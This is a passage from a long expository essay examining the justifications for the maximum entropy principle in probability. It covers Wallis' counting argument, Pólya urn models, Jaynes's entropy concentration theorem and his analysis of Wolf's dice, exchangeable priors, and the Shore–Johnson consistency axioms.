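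The mathematician Jeff Paris, who worked on MaxEnt as a rule for common-sense reasoning, was less troubled. In his framework, a person's knowledge consists of probabilities for sentences built from a stock of basic yes-or-no statements. If we add a statement about which we know nothing, say that it is raining in Lima, every possibility splits into a rainy and a dry version. The number of boxes doubles, but the probabilities of the old sentences stay the same. *What You See Is What You Get* (Paris, 2014) lists language dependence among the misunderstandings of MaxEnt. That is fair for additions of this kind, but splitting only the value 2 is a different kind of change, because it adds a distinction within 2 and none within 1 or 3. A defender can reply that a person who makes this split is using additional information and ought to get a different answer.

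Jon Williamson, a philosopher who defends MaxEnt as a norm of belief, went further in *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) by treating a person's language as a kind of evidence. People tend to coin words for distinctions that have proved useful, so an established vocabulary reflects something about the world. I find this persuasive for the chemist's list of elements, which chemists reached after centuries of failed alternatives. The argument is much weaker for a quantity whose values we happened to label 1, 2 and 3.

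### Why should the tosses be independent?

Multiplicity matters because no toss affects another. With ten units and three equal boxes, there are 59,049 sequences of tosses but only 66 sets of counts. Independent tosses make every sequence equally probable, so a set of counts is more probable the more sequences produce it. Someone might object that a unit of probability has no identity. Putting two units on 1, three on 2 and five on 3 gives the same assignment whichever units went where. On this view, the 66 assignments should be treated as equally probable instead.

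On that rule, the four results with mean 2.3 would each have a quarter of the accepted plays, and their average would be (0.15, 0.40, 0.45). As the number of units grows, the average approaches the midpoint of the range of distributions that fit, which is

(0.175, 0.35, 0.475)

All the results would be equally probable, so none would be the most probable. Niven noted this about counting schemes that give every set of counts the same weight, and used the average instead. Using more and smaller units would not make the accepted plays cluster either, and half of them would still have p_2 below 0.175 or above 0.525.

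These odds arise from an urn that starts with one ball of each of three colours. Each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same colour, and after ten draws every set of counts is equally probable. Niven and Grendar (2008), in *Generalized Maxwell-Boltzmann, Bose-Einstein, Fermi-Dirac and Acharya-Swamy Statistics and the Pólya Urn Model*, studied a family of such urns, named after George Pólya, in which each draw can add balls of the same colour, remove the drawn ball, or leave the urn as it was. Only the last case, with a large number of draws, leads to relative entropy. The others lead to different functions, and so to different answers.

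Their formulas cover urns whose initial number of balls is proportional to the number of draws. For the three-value problem with equal colours, they give the results in the middle of this table.

| How the units fall | Answer for a mean of 2.3 |
|---|---|
| Independently, one box per value | (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) |
| Independently, two boxes for the value 2 | (0.1225, 0.455, 0.4225) |
| Each draw adds a ball of the same colour; the urn starts with as many balls as there will be draws | (0.200, 0.301, 0.500) |
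| Each draw removes a ball; the urn starts with twice as many balls as there will be draws | (0.183, 0.333, 0.483) |
| Every set of counts equally probable (average) | (0.175, 0.350, 0.475) |

In this problem, the way the units fall matters less than the list of boxes, but that isn't true of every problem. Niven also examined indistinguishable boxes, for which only the pattern of counts matters. When six distinguishable units fall into six such boxes, the most probable pattern is three units in one box, two in another and one in a third, rather than one in each. This scheme can't apply to the three-value problem because the boxes there carry different values.

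Grendár and Grendár had already written in their earlier paper that the counting argument assumes the draws are independent and all have the same probabilities, so it seems to support MaxEnt only in such cases. This is correct for real draws or particles, and an investigator can find out whether they are independent. Wallis' units are imaginary, so their independence can't be investigated, and the defender has to give some other reason for assuming independence.

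One reply is that we design the game, and independent tosses are what a blindfolded friend with no information would produce. But the urn with equally probable counts is mathematically the same as independent tosses at boxes of unknown size, where every way of dividing the space between the boxes is equally probable. So the rival game also represents ignorance, arguably a deeper kind, because Wallis' version treats the boxes as known to be equal. The defender can answer that we choose the sizes of the boxes rather than discover them, and we make them equal because we have no reason to favour any value. The rival game also has the list problem, since splitting the value 2 moves its average answer from (0.175, 0.35, 0.475) to about (0.117, 0.467, 0.417).

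The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same choice in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), when looking for a starting point for inductive reasoning. He rejected equal probabilities for all sequences because they make it impossible to learn from experience. If ten draws in a row produce a 3, the probability of a 3 on the next draw is still 1/3. With equal probabilities for all sets of counts, which Carnap preferred, it rises to 11/13. This is a serious objection to using equally probable sequences to model or forecast real observations. It doesn't apply to the game as Wallis meant it, because no one observes Wallis' units or tries to predict the next one from the last.

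### Why discard, and why report the winner?

Instead of discarding a result that doesn't fit, we could repair it. With many units, the friend's raw results nearly always lie close to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has a mean of 2. The smallest change that raises the mean to 2.3, measured by straight-line distance, gives (0.183, 0.333, 0.483). So the choice to discard results rather than repair them affects the answer.

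There is a good reason to discard results that don't fit the information rather than repair them. Discarding only rules results out and leaves the odds between the rest unchanged, so if we accept the odds that the tosses produced, it adds no preference of its own. Repairing a result requires a further decision about how to measure the size of a change, and straight-line distance is only one option.

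It is harder to explain why facts about the quantity should determine which results of the friend's penny tosses we keep. Ordinarily we condition on an event when we learn that it happened, but nobody has learned anything about the tosses. The best defense is that a distribution with the wrong mean contradicts what we know, so we reject it and use the game to choose among the rest. The check is then not evidence about the tosses. This is coherent, but it means the rule has the form of Bayesian conditioning without its usual justification. MaxEnt can also conflict with conditioning on facts about the quantity itself.

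Jaynes worried that play stops at the first acceptable result, and this is a serious problem when there are few units. With ten units, almost half of the people who played with the same information would get a result other than the most probable one. This would violate Jaynes's demand that the same information lead to the same probabilities, so a fair game doesn't necessarily give the right result.

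Jaynes's remedy, averaging over the acceptable results, removes the luck. It also has a justification that reporting the winner lacks, because if we are unsure which of several distributions to use and give each a weight, then by the ordinary rules of probability we should use the weighted average. The winner and the average converge as the units get smaller, but only because the tosses are independent. If every set of counts were equally probable, different plays would still give quite different answers however small the units, and only the average would be stable.

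### Is the argument circular?

Wallis' argument uses probabilities to justify a rule for choosing probabilities, so it may seem circular to someone who wants to know where probabilities come from.

None of the derivation's steps relies on MaxEnt, so it is not circular in a damaging way. The tossing needs only the standard rules for combining probabilities and equal probabilities for the boxes. The conclusion also covers cases in which the evidence favours some values over others, which equal probabilities alone can't handle. The review *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) likewise treats maximising multiplicity and MaxEnt inference as conceptually distinct procedures that lead to the same calculation when all the individual arrangements have equal weight. The derivation therefore reduces a problem with partial information to one with none, which is a gain only for those who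 already accept the principle of indifference.

Justifying the rules of the game risks circularity. Niven (2007) observed in *Origins of the Combinatorial Basis of Entropy* that the counting approach replaces the problem of justifying an entropy function with the deeper problem of justifying the probabilities of the counts. Niven surveyed several sources for these probabilities. We can propose a model and see whether its predictions fail, but Wallis' units give us no predictions to test. We can work backwards from an observed distribution, but in Wallis' problem the distribution is what we are looking for. We can derive the probabilities by minimising relative entropy at a higher level, but that makes the argument circular. The remaining source is symmetry, and Niven remarked that without it we need some other method.

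Jaynes came close to the circular argument in the 1968 paper. He maximised entropy over all possible sequences of trials, given only the expected number of successes, and found that the trials came out independent. He concluded that without information about correlations we shouldn't assume any. This is a sound demonstration that MaxEnt agrees with the usual theory of repeated trials, but using it to justify making the friend's tosses independent would assume the rule that the tosses are supposed to establish.

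The defender has to assume independence and equal boxes, but can fairly say that every argument starts from some assumptions. These are at least easy to understand, and someone who rejects them can state exactly which box should be larger or which toss should influence another. In the three-value problem, a person who suspects that 2 can arise in two ways should use four boxes. Someone without that suspicion has some reason to answer (0.195, 0.310, 0.495), but that reason is only as strong as their confidence in the list of three.

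## Does the counting show what frequencies to expect?

The units in Wallis' game are imaginary, but the same arithmetic applies to real events. If we throw a die N times, the multiplicity W counts sequences of throws, and most of the sequences with a given average have frequencies close to the MaxEnt probabilities. This is a fact about sequences, whereas Wallis' conclusion was about how strongly to believe something. We can use it to predict the frequencies only if we have a reason to expect the actual sequence to be like most of the others.

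### How tightly the frequencies cluster

Jaynes (1979), in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, worked out how close "close" is. Suppose an experiment has m possible results, we repeat it N times, and we know k averages. Let H be the entropy of the observed frequencies and H_max the greatest entropy that the averages allow. Among all the sequences with those averages, the quantity

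2N(H_max − H)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − k − 1 degrees of freedom. (This is the distribution of a sum of that many squared standard normal errors. The degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which the frequencies can still vary.)

While rechecking some old dice calculations, Jaynes noticed by accident that N(H_max − H) was in every case half the value of chi-squared, the usual statistic for testing whether counts fit a theory. We can see why from the identity H(r) = H(p) − D(r‖p), which holds for any r with the same averages as the MaxEnt distribution p. If the observed frequencies f are near p, the relative entropy D(f‖p) is about ½ Σ (f_i − p_i)²/p_i, and multiplying this by N gives half of chi-squared.

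If a die averages 4.5 over 1,000 throws, the frequencies of its six faces must sum to one and give that average, which leaves four degrees of freedom. Among the sequences with this average, 2,000 times the gap between the maximum entropy, 1.6136, and the sequence's entropy approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. A chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom is below 9.49 in 95 percent of cases, so 95 percent of these sequences have entropy within about 0.005 of the maximum, or above 1.609. For 99.99 percent of them, the entropy is above 1.602.

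In the three-value problem, suppose the quantity has been 1, 2 or 3 on each of 1,000 occasions, with an average of 2.3. In 95 percent of the sequences with that average, the share of 2s is between about 28 and 34 percent. MaxEnt gives 2 a probability of 31 percent.

### What an average reveals about the trials behind it

In 1981 Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover proved a related result, the conditional limit theorem. If someone knows only the average of N independent draws from a distribution q, then as N grows, their probabilities for any one draw approach the distribution with that mean and the least relative entropy from q. If q is uniform, this is the MaxEnt distribution. So for someone who knows only that 1,000 throws of a fair die averaged 4.5, the probability that the seventeenth throw was a six is about 0.347.

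A die loaded to have the MaxEnt probabilities for a mean of 4.5 gives each sequence of throws a probability proportional to e^{λS}, where S is the total number of spots. Sequences with the same total share this factor, so once we fix the total, the loaded die gives each sequence the same probability as a fair die does. But we'd expect the loaded die to average 4.5, so learning that it did hardly changes its probabilities for a single throw.

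Grünwald's *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) extended the result from one draw to many. As N grows, the first M draws jointly behave more and more like independent draws from the MaxEnt distribution, as long as M becomes a vanishing fraction of N. Grünwald also bounded the error for patterns in the whole sequence. The loaded die gives a total of exactly 4,500 about once in 120 runs of 1,000 throws, so any pattern it produces less than once in a million runs occurs in at most about one in 8,000 of the sequences with that total.

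Most results of this kind describe what happens as N grows without limit, and apply only to values of N for which the constraints can hold exactly. *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints* (Oikonomou and Grünwald, 2015) removes both restrictions. A user chooses how exactly the constraints must hold, how near the frequencies must be to the MaxEnt distribution, and what share of sequences must be that near. The method then calculates an N beyond which at least that share is guaranteed to be near enough. The choices can't be independent, because a loose constraint moves the point around which the sequences cluster, as a tolerance on the mean did in Wallis' game. If that point moves too far, no N will bring most sequences within the chosen distance of the exact MaxEnt distribution.

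Oikonomou and Grünwald stressed that their setting contains no probabilities, only counting. With five balls and three bins, for example, there are 243 ways to place the balls and 21 possible sets of frequencies. The six most even sets account for more than half of the ways. Relying only on counting makes the theorem very secure, but the theorem alone gives no grounds for expecting one of the 243 ways rather than another.

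### Wolf's dice

Jaynes tried this on real data. In the mid-nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded the results, and Jaynes analysed those for the white die.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws | 3,246 | 3,449 | 2,897 | 2,841 | 3,635 | 3,932 |
| Observed frequency | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.145 | 0.142 | 0.182 | 0.197 |
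| MaxEnt, average spots only | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.169 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| MaxEnt, average spots and share of 3s and 4s | 0.164 | 0.170 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.187 | 0.193 |

The die was not fair. A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, give or take 53, and this one showed 599 more sixes than that. The online post *Wolf's Dice* calculates that the counts are about 10⁵⁰ times more probable if we treat every set of face probabilities as equally likely than if the die was fair. With no constraints, 2N(H_max − H) is 271 for these counts, while by the concentration theorem 95 percent of sequences would have a value below 11.1.

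Jaynes looked for physical causes. The maker had hollowed out the pips, so the face with six pips was lighter than the opposite face with one, and would tend to land on top. The difference between opposite faces is five pips for 6 and 1, three for 5 and 2, and one for 4 and 3. A constraint on the average number of spots captures exactly this pattern. Wolf's average was 3.598, rather than the 3.5 expected of a fair die. Adding that constraint reduces 2N(H_max − H) only to 204, far above the 95 percent limit of 9.5.

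The remaining discrepancy is in 3 and 4, which are opposite each other and both came up too rarely. Jaynes suggested that someone cutting a cube can easily make two of the dimensions match but will find the third harder. A die that is slightly too long in one direction will land on its ends less often. Jaynes therefore added a second constraint, which in effect fixes the combined share of 3s and 4s at the observed 28.7 percent. With this constraint, the statistic falls to 9.4, and no face differs from its predicted count by more than a hundred throws.

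Whether 9.4 is a poor fit depends on the number of degrees of freedom. In an article written just before the 1979 paper, Jaynes had argued for five, in which case a value this large would turn up nearly one time in ten and need no explanation. He admitted that the argument was hastily concocted and that it bothered him. With six faces and two averages, the concentration theorem gives three degrees of freedom, and the chance drops to about one in forty. This is weak evidence that the die had a further, smaller defect. The faces that came up more often than the second model predicts are 2, 3 and 6, which meet at a corner, so a small chip there would be a plausible cause.

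I find this the most impressive use of the rule, but it is not a forecast, because Jaynes took both averages from the same 20,000 throws that the model was supposed to explain. That left only three degrees of freedom to test. Someone who had predicted the frequencies from the average alone would have wrongly expected more 3s than 1s. Only about one in 10⁴² sequences with Wolf's average has entropy as low as his. Wolf got such a sequence because the die did not give every sequence with that average an equal chance.

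### All the constraints actually operating

Jaynes knew that the theorem can predict something only if the information used includes, as Grünwald quotes him, "all the constraints actually operating in the random experiment". If it does, the MaxEnt distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely to be observed.

The theorem depends heavily on this condition. In the earlier example of the bent coin, where the quantity is 1 plus the number of heads in two tosses, the mean is 2.3, but as the number of trials grows, the share of 2s approaches 45.5 percent, not MaxEnt's 31 percent. We could explain the mismatch by saying that we left out a second operating constraint. But we could explain any mismatch this way, because any set of positive frequencies p_i is the MaxEnt distribution for some constraint, such as one that fixes the average of log p_i at its actual value. If "operating" means only "needed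 to get the right answer", the condition makes the theorem true by definition.

The condition is informative only when we have an independent way to list the constraints. We had one for Wolf's die, because we could measure its hollow pips and uneven cut with callipers and a balance. An observer who knows only that an unknown process produced an average of 4.5 has no such way to list them.

Which sequences form the overwhelming majority also depends on the information we have included so far. Grünwald considers someone who knows that the die averages 4.5 and then learns that fours and fives each come up half the time. These frequencies have the same average, but with 1,000 throws, only about one in 10³⁹⁹ of the sequences allowed by the old constraint also satisfies the new one. The overwhelming majority of the remaining sequences have frequencies close to the new MaxEnt distribution. So however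 large the majority is under the current constraints, the next piece of information can rule it out.

Knowing more averages also won't help if the trials influence each other as they do in Pólya's urn, where the results that fit those averages never cluster around one set of frequencies.

### The poorly informed robot

Counting every sequence equally is itself a probability model. It gives each sequence of N throws the probability 1/6ᴺ, as a fair die with independent throws would. This is an odd assumption to keep when the average is 4.5, because a fair die would produce exactly that average over 1,000 throws less than once in 10⁷⁹ attempts. Almost anyone who saw that average would stop believing that the die was fair.

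The model makes that impossible. In his textbook, Jaynes imagined what he called a poorly informed robot, which knows only the number of trials in an experiment and that each has the same possible results. It assigns equal probabilities to all sequences of results. Suppose the trials are throws of a die, and we tell the robot that the first 1,000 averaged 4.5. Each sequence of 1,000 throws with that average can be followed by any of the six faces, so exactly one sixth of the resulting sequences of 1,001 throws end with a six. The robot's probability for a six on throw 1,001 is therefore still 1/6, even though its probability for a six on throw 17 has risen to 0.347. As we saw earlier, Carnap rejected equally probable sequences because of this failure to learn. Jaynes regarded the robot's answer as correct for a reasoner that has no information linking one trial to another.

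The theorems of van Campenhout and Cover, and of Grünwald, apply to throws that were included in the average, while people usually want to predict throws that weren't. Grünwald describes the ordinary use of MaxEnt as predicting new data from the same source, and offers the theorems as one justification for it. They justify it only if we also assume that the new throws will have roughly the same average as the old ones, and someone who believes all sequences are equally probable has no reason to assume that. One reader of the online post *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*, who had already gone through Jaynes's book, was puzzled by this step from a past average to an expected value for the future.

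### Models that learn

To learn from past throws, we need a model in which they affect the probabilities of later ones. The simplest such models are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of the results. Bruno de Finetti proved that if this holds for sequences of any length, we are reasoning as if the throws were independent, with fixed long-run frequencies q that we don't know. Our beliefs about q before seeing any data form a prior density over its possible values. The poorly informed robot puts all of its prior on q = (1/6, …, 1/6), so no evidence can change it.

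Porta Mana (2009), in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, asked which prior would lead to MaxEnt. The answer is one whose density is proportional to

L! / [(Lq_1)! … (Lq_6)!]

This is the multiplicity formula with L units in place of n. In effect, someone who uses this prior plays Wallis' game with L units to decide how much to believe in each set of long-run frequencies. If L is large, they strongly expect the frequencies to be nearly even.

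Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, explains how the rule emerges. When N and L are both large, the weight on q after we observe frequencies f is roughly proportional to

e^{−N·D(f‖q) + L·H(q)}

and we add this up over every f that has the known average. If N is much larger than L, the first term confines q to distributions with that average. Among those, the second term then favours the one with the most entropy, and the prediction for the next throw is the MaxEnt distribution. If L is much larger than N, the second term wins, and the prediction stays near 1/6 for every face whatever the data. The order matters, and MaxEnt appears only when the data are plentiful by comparison with L.

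The difference is large when there are few throws. This table, from Porta Mana's earlier calculations, shows the probability of a six on the next throw after a run of only sixes.

| Sixes in a row | MaxEnt | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 50 | Fair and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 18.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 36.9% | 32.3% | 19.8% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 100% | 57.5% | 50.0% | 24.8% | 16.7% |

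The MaxEnt column treats the observed average of 6 as an expected value, and the only distribution with that expected value makes a six certain, which nobody would conclude from seeing one six. For an ordinary die, Porta Mana thought an L of about 50 or a little more was reasonable, and he still considered MaxEnt too confident after twelve throws.

MaxEnt can be wrong about throws already made when the sample is small. If two throws average 5, they were a four and a six or two fives, so neither was a one, two or three. MaxEnt still gives those three faces a combined probability of 13 percent. A defender can say that we should have added their impossibility as a constraint. Porta Mana replies that an exchangeable model rules them out automatically, while with MaxEnt somebody has to notice that they are impossible.

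The exchangeable answers also break the rule that the expected value should equal the observed average. After six throws that average 5, the model with L = 5 gives an expected value of about 4.1 for the next throw. Its distribution has an entropy of 1.72, against 1.37 for MaxEnt. Jaynes took higher entropy to mean fewer assumptions, so by his measure MaxEnt assumes more here, although it was meant to assume the least.

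Porta Mana's result supports MaxEnt as an approximation for forecasting, but only for people with a particular prior. Other priors learn just as well but lead to different predictions. Suppose the three-value quantity has averaged 2.3 over a very large number of trials. If we began by treating every q as equally likely, our prediction for the next trial approaches (0.175, 0.350, 0.475), the same answer as when every set of counts was equally probable. Another family of priors follows from assuming that our probability for a value depends only on the number of trials and how often that value came up, and not on how the rest were divided. If a prior in this family strongly favours even frequencies, and the number of trials is large relative to the strength of that preference, the prediction approaches (0.204, 0.291, 0.504), which maximises Σ log p_i rather than Shannon entropy. MaxEnt's (0.195,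 0.310, 0.495) lies between the two.

The differences are small in this problem. It bothers me more that the assumption behind the last prior is easy to state and to argue about, whereas Porta Mana could find no comparable assumption that leads to the multiplicity prior. We could choose the multiplicity prior by maximising entropy over the possible priors, but we'd then have to justify doing that, which raises the same question again. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) recovers the rule by letting the prior concentrate on the maximum-entropy hypothesis, but there too we must supply a further prior if we don't know the model's parameters or how strictly the constraints hold.

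The exponential form also follows from assuming that only the average of past trials matters for predicting later ones. Porta Mana argues against reading MaxEnt this way because the assumption is far stronger than it looks. Someone who made it about Wolf's die would predict from the average of 3.598 and could not change any prediction after learning that 3s and 4s made up only 28.7 percent of the throws. MaxEnt users do change their predictions, adding each new average as a constraint. The exchangeable model allows this too, and with enough throws its predictions would have reflected the die's uneven cut as soon as someone reported the share of 3s and 4s.

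## What do Shore and Johnson's consistency axioms prove?

Wallis' game and the frequency theorems both reach MaxEnt by counting sequences, and both need a reason to count every sequence equally. John Shore and Rodney Johnson, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, instead asked what a procedure for using new information must be like if it never gives conflicting answers. They published their argument in a laboratory report, *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1978), and in a journal in 1980.

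Shore and Johnson thought that the earlier justifications were indirect, because Shannon's conditions apply to a measure of uncertainty and not to a method of inference. They placed conditions on the method itself, all based on the principle that if a problem can be solved in two ways, the two answers should agree. Richard Cox had derived the ordinary rules of probability from a similar requirement.

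In Shore and Johnson's set-up, a system has an unknown true probability distribution. Someone starts with an estimate q, which gives every state a positive probability, and then learns information I about the true distribution. The new estimate is p = q∘I, where ∘ stands for an updating procedure that is not yet specified.

Shore and Johnson assumed that the information consists of expected values, or of upper or lower bounds on them, and that the procedure picks p by minimising some function F(p, q) over the distributions that fit the information. They didn't assume that F measures information, distance or anything else. Two functions count as equivalent if they always have their minimum at the same distribution.

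### The four axioms

The uniqueness axiom requires q∘I to be a single distribution. If we learn only that the value 1 has probability 0.5, a rule that minimizes the largest probability can't choose between (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), because the largest probability is 0.5 in both. The axiom therefore excludes this rule. MaxEnt never produces ties when the information consists of expected values and bounds, because any mixture of two distributions that fit them also fits. It can produce ties with other kinds of information. If we knew only that the mean was either 1.7 or 2.3, the distributions (0.495, 0.310, 0.195) and (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) would tie for the highest entropy.

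The invariance axiom requires the answer not to depend on the coordinates. If Γ stands for a change of coordinates, then

(Γq)∘(ΓI) = Γ(q∘I)

In the cube example, a starting density spread evenly over the side length and an expected side of 2.3 centimetres gave a 27.8 percent probability that the side is below 2 centimetres. If we first convert both the starting density and the information into volumes, we must again get 27.8 percent for a volume below 8 cubic centimetres. For a list of separate values, the only change of coordinates is to relabel them.

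System independence concerns two systems with separate information about each. It requires that we get the same result whether we treat them one at a time or together:

(q q′)∘(I ∧ I′) = (q∘I)(q′∘I′)

Two quantities can each be 1, 2 or 3, and each has a mean of 2.3. If we apply the rule to each separately, each is 3 with probability 0.495, so both are 3 with probability 0.245. If we instead apply the rule once to all nine pairs, we must get 0.245 again.

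A rule that minimises Σ p_i²/q_i fails this test. With equal starting probabilities, it picks the distribution nearest to the even one by straight-line distance, which for one quantity is (0.183, 0.333, 0.483). Dimitrov's *On Shannon-Jaynes Entropy and Fisher Information* uses three imagined researchers to show how such a rule goes wrong. A measures the average of the first quantity and B the average of the second, and each then reads about the other's result. C learns both results at once from the literature. With this rule, A and B both conclude that the probability of two 3s is 0.234, but C gets 0.211. C also treats the two quantities as related, although none of the researchers has any information linking them. After learning that one quantity is 3, C lowers the probability that the other is 3 from 0.483 to 0.437.

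Subset independence concerns a single system whose states fall into groups S_1, S_2 and so on. Let M be the total probability of each group, I_i the information about what happens within group i, and I all of this information about the groups together. Writing q*S for the probabilities given that the state is in S, the axiom is

(q∘(I ∧ M))*S_i = (q*S_i)∘I_i

Suppose a quantity takes whole-number values from 1 to 6. We know that it is 3 or less with probability 0.6, and that its mean is 2.3 when it is 3 or less. Given that the value is 3 or less, the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 must be those of the three-value problem, whatever we know about 4, 5 and 6. MaxEnt meets this requirement. Starting from equal probabilities, it assigns 0.117, 0.186 and 0.297 to 1, 2 and 3, which are 0.6 times the three-value answer, and 0.133 to each of 4, 5 and 6.

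### From the axioms to the logarithm

The proof has three steps, and each uses one of the axioms to narrow down F.

Subset independence makes F a sum. Suppose we know the total probability of three states and the expected value of a quantity a within them. At the minimum, the derivative of F with respect to each p_i must equal α + λa_i, where α and λ are Lagrange multipliers. Writing F_i for that derivative, we get

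(F_1 − F_2)/(F_2 − F_3) = (a_1 − a_2)/(a_2 − a_3)

The right side depends only on the information about the three states. By the axiom, their probabilities stay the same when we learn something about the other states, so the left side can't depend on the other probabilities. A sum with one term for each state satisfies this, because each derivative involves only its own state. Shore and Johnson proved that any F satisfying the axioms is equivalent to such a sum, Σ f(p_i, q_i). The function f is the same for every state because relabeling the states can't change the result.

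Invariance determines how the starting distribution enters. For a continuous quantity the sum is an integral, ∫ f(p(x), q(x)) dx. Suppose we stretch the coordinate by a factor J around some point. Both densities are divided by J, and the interval becomes J times as wide, so f(p, q) becomes J·f(p/J, q/J). If no choice of J may change the answer, these two expressions must be equal, apart from terms that don't affect the minimum. Choosing J = q, which makes the starting density equal to 1 everywhere, gives f(p, q) = q·f(p/q, 1). So only the ratio p/q matters, and we can write F as

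F = ∫ p h(p/q) dx

for some function h.

System independence then gives the logarithm. Let r = p/q, and let g(r) be the derivative of r·h(r). If our information is the expected value of x, then at the minimum g(r) = α + λx. For a second system with information about y, the ratio r′ satisfies a similar equation. When we treat the systems together, the minimum satisfies g = α + λx + μy, and the axiom requires the ratio for the pair to be r·r′. So g of a product must be a function of x plus a function of y, however we choose the two systems. Only the logarithm turns products into sums in this way, so g(r) = A log r + B. Integrating, we get

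F = A ∫ p log(p/q) dx + constant

This is relative entropy, up to a constant factor and an added constant.

The rule that minimises Σ p_i²/q_i also satisfies uniqueness, invariance and subset independence, as do rules based on many other powers of the ratio p_i/q_i. Only system independence excludes them, so the case for the logarithm is no stronger than the case for that axiom.

Dimitrov thinks the proof goes wrong near its end, where Shore and Johnson replace one function with an equivalent one and apply the condition for independent systems only to the replacement. But the axiom is about which distribution the procedure picks, and equivalent functions give the same one, so the replacement is harmless if we accept the equation for system independence. Uffink and Karbelkar (1986), in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference*, reject the uniqueness claim because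 they think consistency alone doesn't justify such a strong condition, which *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) calls "strong system independence".

### What the theorem covers

Shore and Johnson consider procedures that start from a distribution, take in expected values or bounds on them, and minimise some function. They prove that any such procedure satisfying their axioms always picks the distribution with the least relative entropy from the starting one. If the starting distribution is uniform, this is the distribution with the greatest entropy. They also checked that relative entropy satisfies all four axioms, since axioms that seem reasonable can contradict one another. Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, describes this kind of argument as eliminative induction. We decide how a general method should behave in a few special cases, then discard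 every candidate that behaves differently. With too many special cases, no candidate is left.

The theorem covers only constraints on expected values. It therefore doesn't cover information about the variance of a quantity whose mean is unknown, or the information that two quantities are independent.

The uniqueness axiom also assumes more than its justification supports. *Constraints and relative entropies in nonextensive statistical mechanics* explains it as the requirement that solving the same problem twice gives the same answer. But someone who says only that p_2 in the three-value problem is between 0 and 0.7 will also give the same answer every time. The axiom requires a single distribution, which excludes this person at the outset, so the theorem can't show that they are inconsistent.

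Nor does the theorem show that the answer is accurate. Shore (2013), in *Relative Entropy, Probabilistic Inference and AI*, gives an identity that may seem to help. If t is the true distribution and the information consists of correct expected values, then

D(t‖q) = D(t‖p) + D(p‖q)

The new estimate p is therefore always nearer to the truth than q was, unless the information changed nothing. For example, if the true distribution in the three-value problem is (0.25, 0.20, 0.55), learning the mean reduces the relative entropy from 0.101 to 0.033. The guarantee is useful, but nearness here means relative entropy, which the rule was built to minimise. Straight-line distance has a similar identity. In the same example, squared distance to the truth falls from 0.072 to 0.027 when we move from the even distribution to the nearest one with the right mean, so someone who prefers least squares can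 claim an equivalent guarantee.

### The 1983 correction

Johnson and Shore's 1983 correction to the 1980 paper adds an axiom that the theorem needs when a quantity takes discrete values. Under this axiom, the starting distribution should not change if it already satisfies the new information.

The second step of the proof shows why. Stretching a coordinate changes the starting density and the new density by the same factor, so only their ratio can matter. Separate values have no coordinate to stretch, and relabelling them leaves each probability as it was. That leaves room for rules that minimise

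Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i^a)

for any fixed number a. All of these rules satisfy the original four axioms in their discrete form. The case a = 1 is relative entropy, and a = 0 is a rule that ignores the starting distribution completely.

Suppose someone starts with (0.25, 0.20, 0.55), which has a mean of 2.3, and then learns that the mean is 2.3.

| Power a | New distribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) |
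| 1 | (0.250, 0.200, 0.550) |
| 2 | (0.290, 0.120, 0.590) |

The person keeps their distribution after learning something they already believed only if a = 1. Plain MaxEnt doesn't need the correction, because raising equal probabilities to any power leaves them equal. The extra axiom matters to people who use relative entropy to revise a non-uniform distribution.

### Doing without the function

Shore and Johnson assumed that the procedure minimises some quantity. Csiszár's *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008) surveys a later result that avoids this assumption. Csiszár defines an inference rule as any way of choosing one distribution for each starting distribution and each set of linear constraints. He also requires every outcome to keep a probability above zero.

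The first two conditions are regularity, which includes the axiom added in 1983, and locality, a relative of subset independence. Together they imply that the rule minimises a sum with one term for each outcome. The next condition, transitivity, says that if we learn a loose constraint and then a tighter one that implies it, we should end up with the same probabilities as if we had learned the tighter one from the start. Jaynes's analysis of Wolf's die satisfies this condition. We get the same probabilities whether we revise the distribution for an average of 3.598 to take account of the share of 3s and 4s, or impose both constraints on an even distribution from the start.

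The last condition, weak scaling, says that if we learn only the combined probability of two outcomes, we should divide it between them in the ratio of their starting probabilities. Someone who starts with (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and learns that outcomes 1 and 2 have a combined probability of 0.5 should end with (0.333, 0.167, 0.5). Many rules satisfy either transitivity or weak scaling, but only relative entropy satisfies both. Csiszár adds that a condition called product consistency, together with the basic conditions, leads to Shannon entropy even when there is no starting distribution.

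This theorem is cleaner than the 1980 one because we don't have to explain why a reasoner should minimise anything. For probabilities, it requires at least five outcomes, so it doesn't apply to the three-value problem on its own. With only three outcomes and one number left to choose, conditions about groups of outcomes have little effect in that problem.

In similar work, Paris (1998) argued in *Common sense and maximum entropy* that a single common-sense principle is enough to characterise maximum entropy in a fairly narrow setting.

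### Does learning the odds change anything else?

In a paper from the 1980s, Hunter objected to subset independence, the fourth of Shore and Johnson's axioms. It requires that if we learn only the total probability of each group of outcomes, the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. Hunter gave two cases where this seems wrong.

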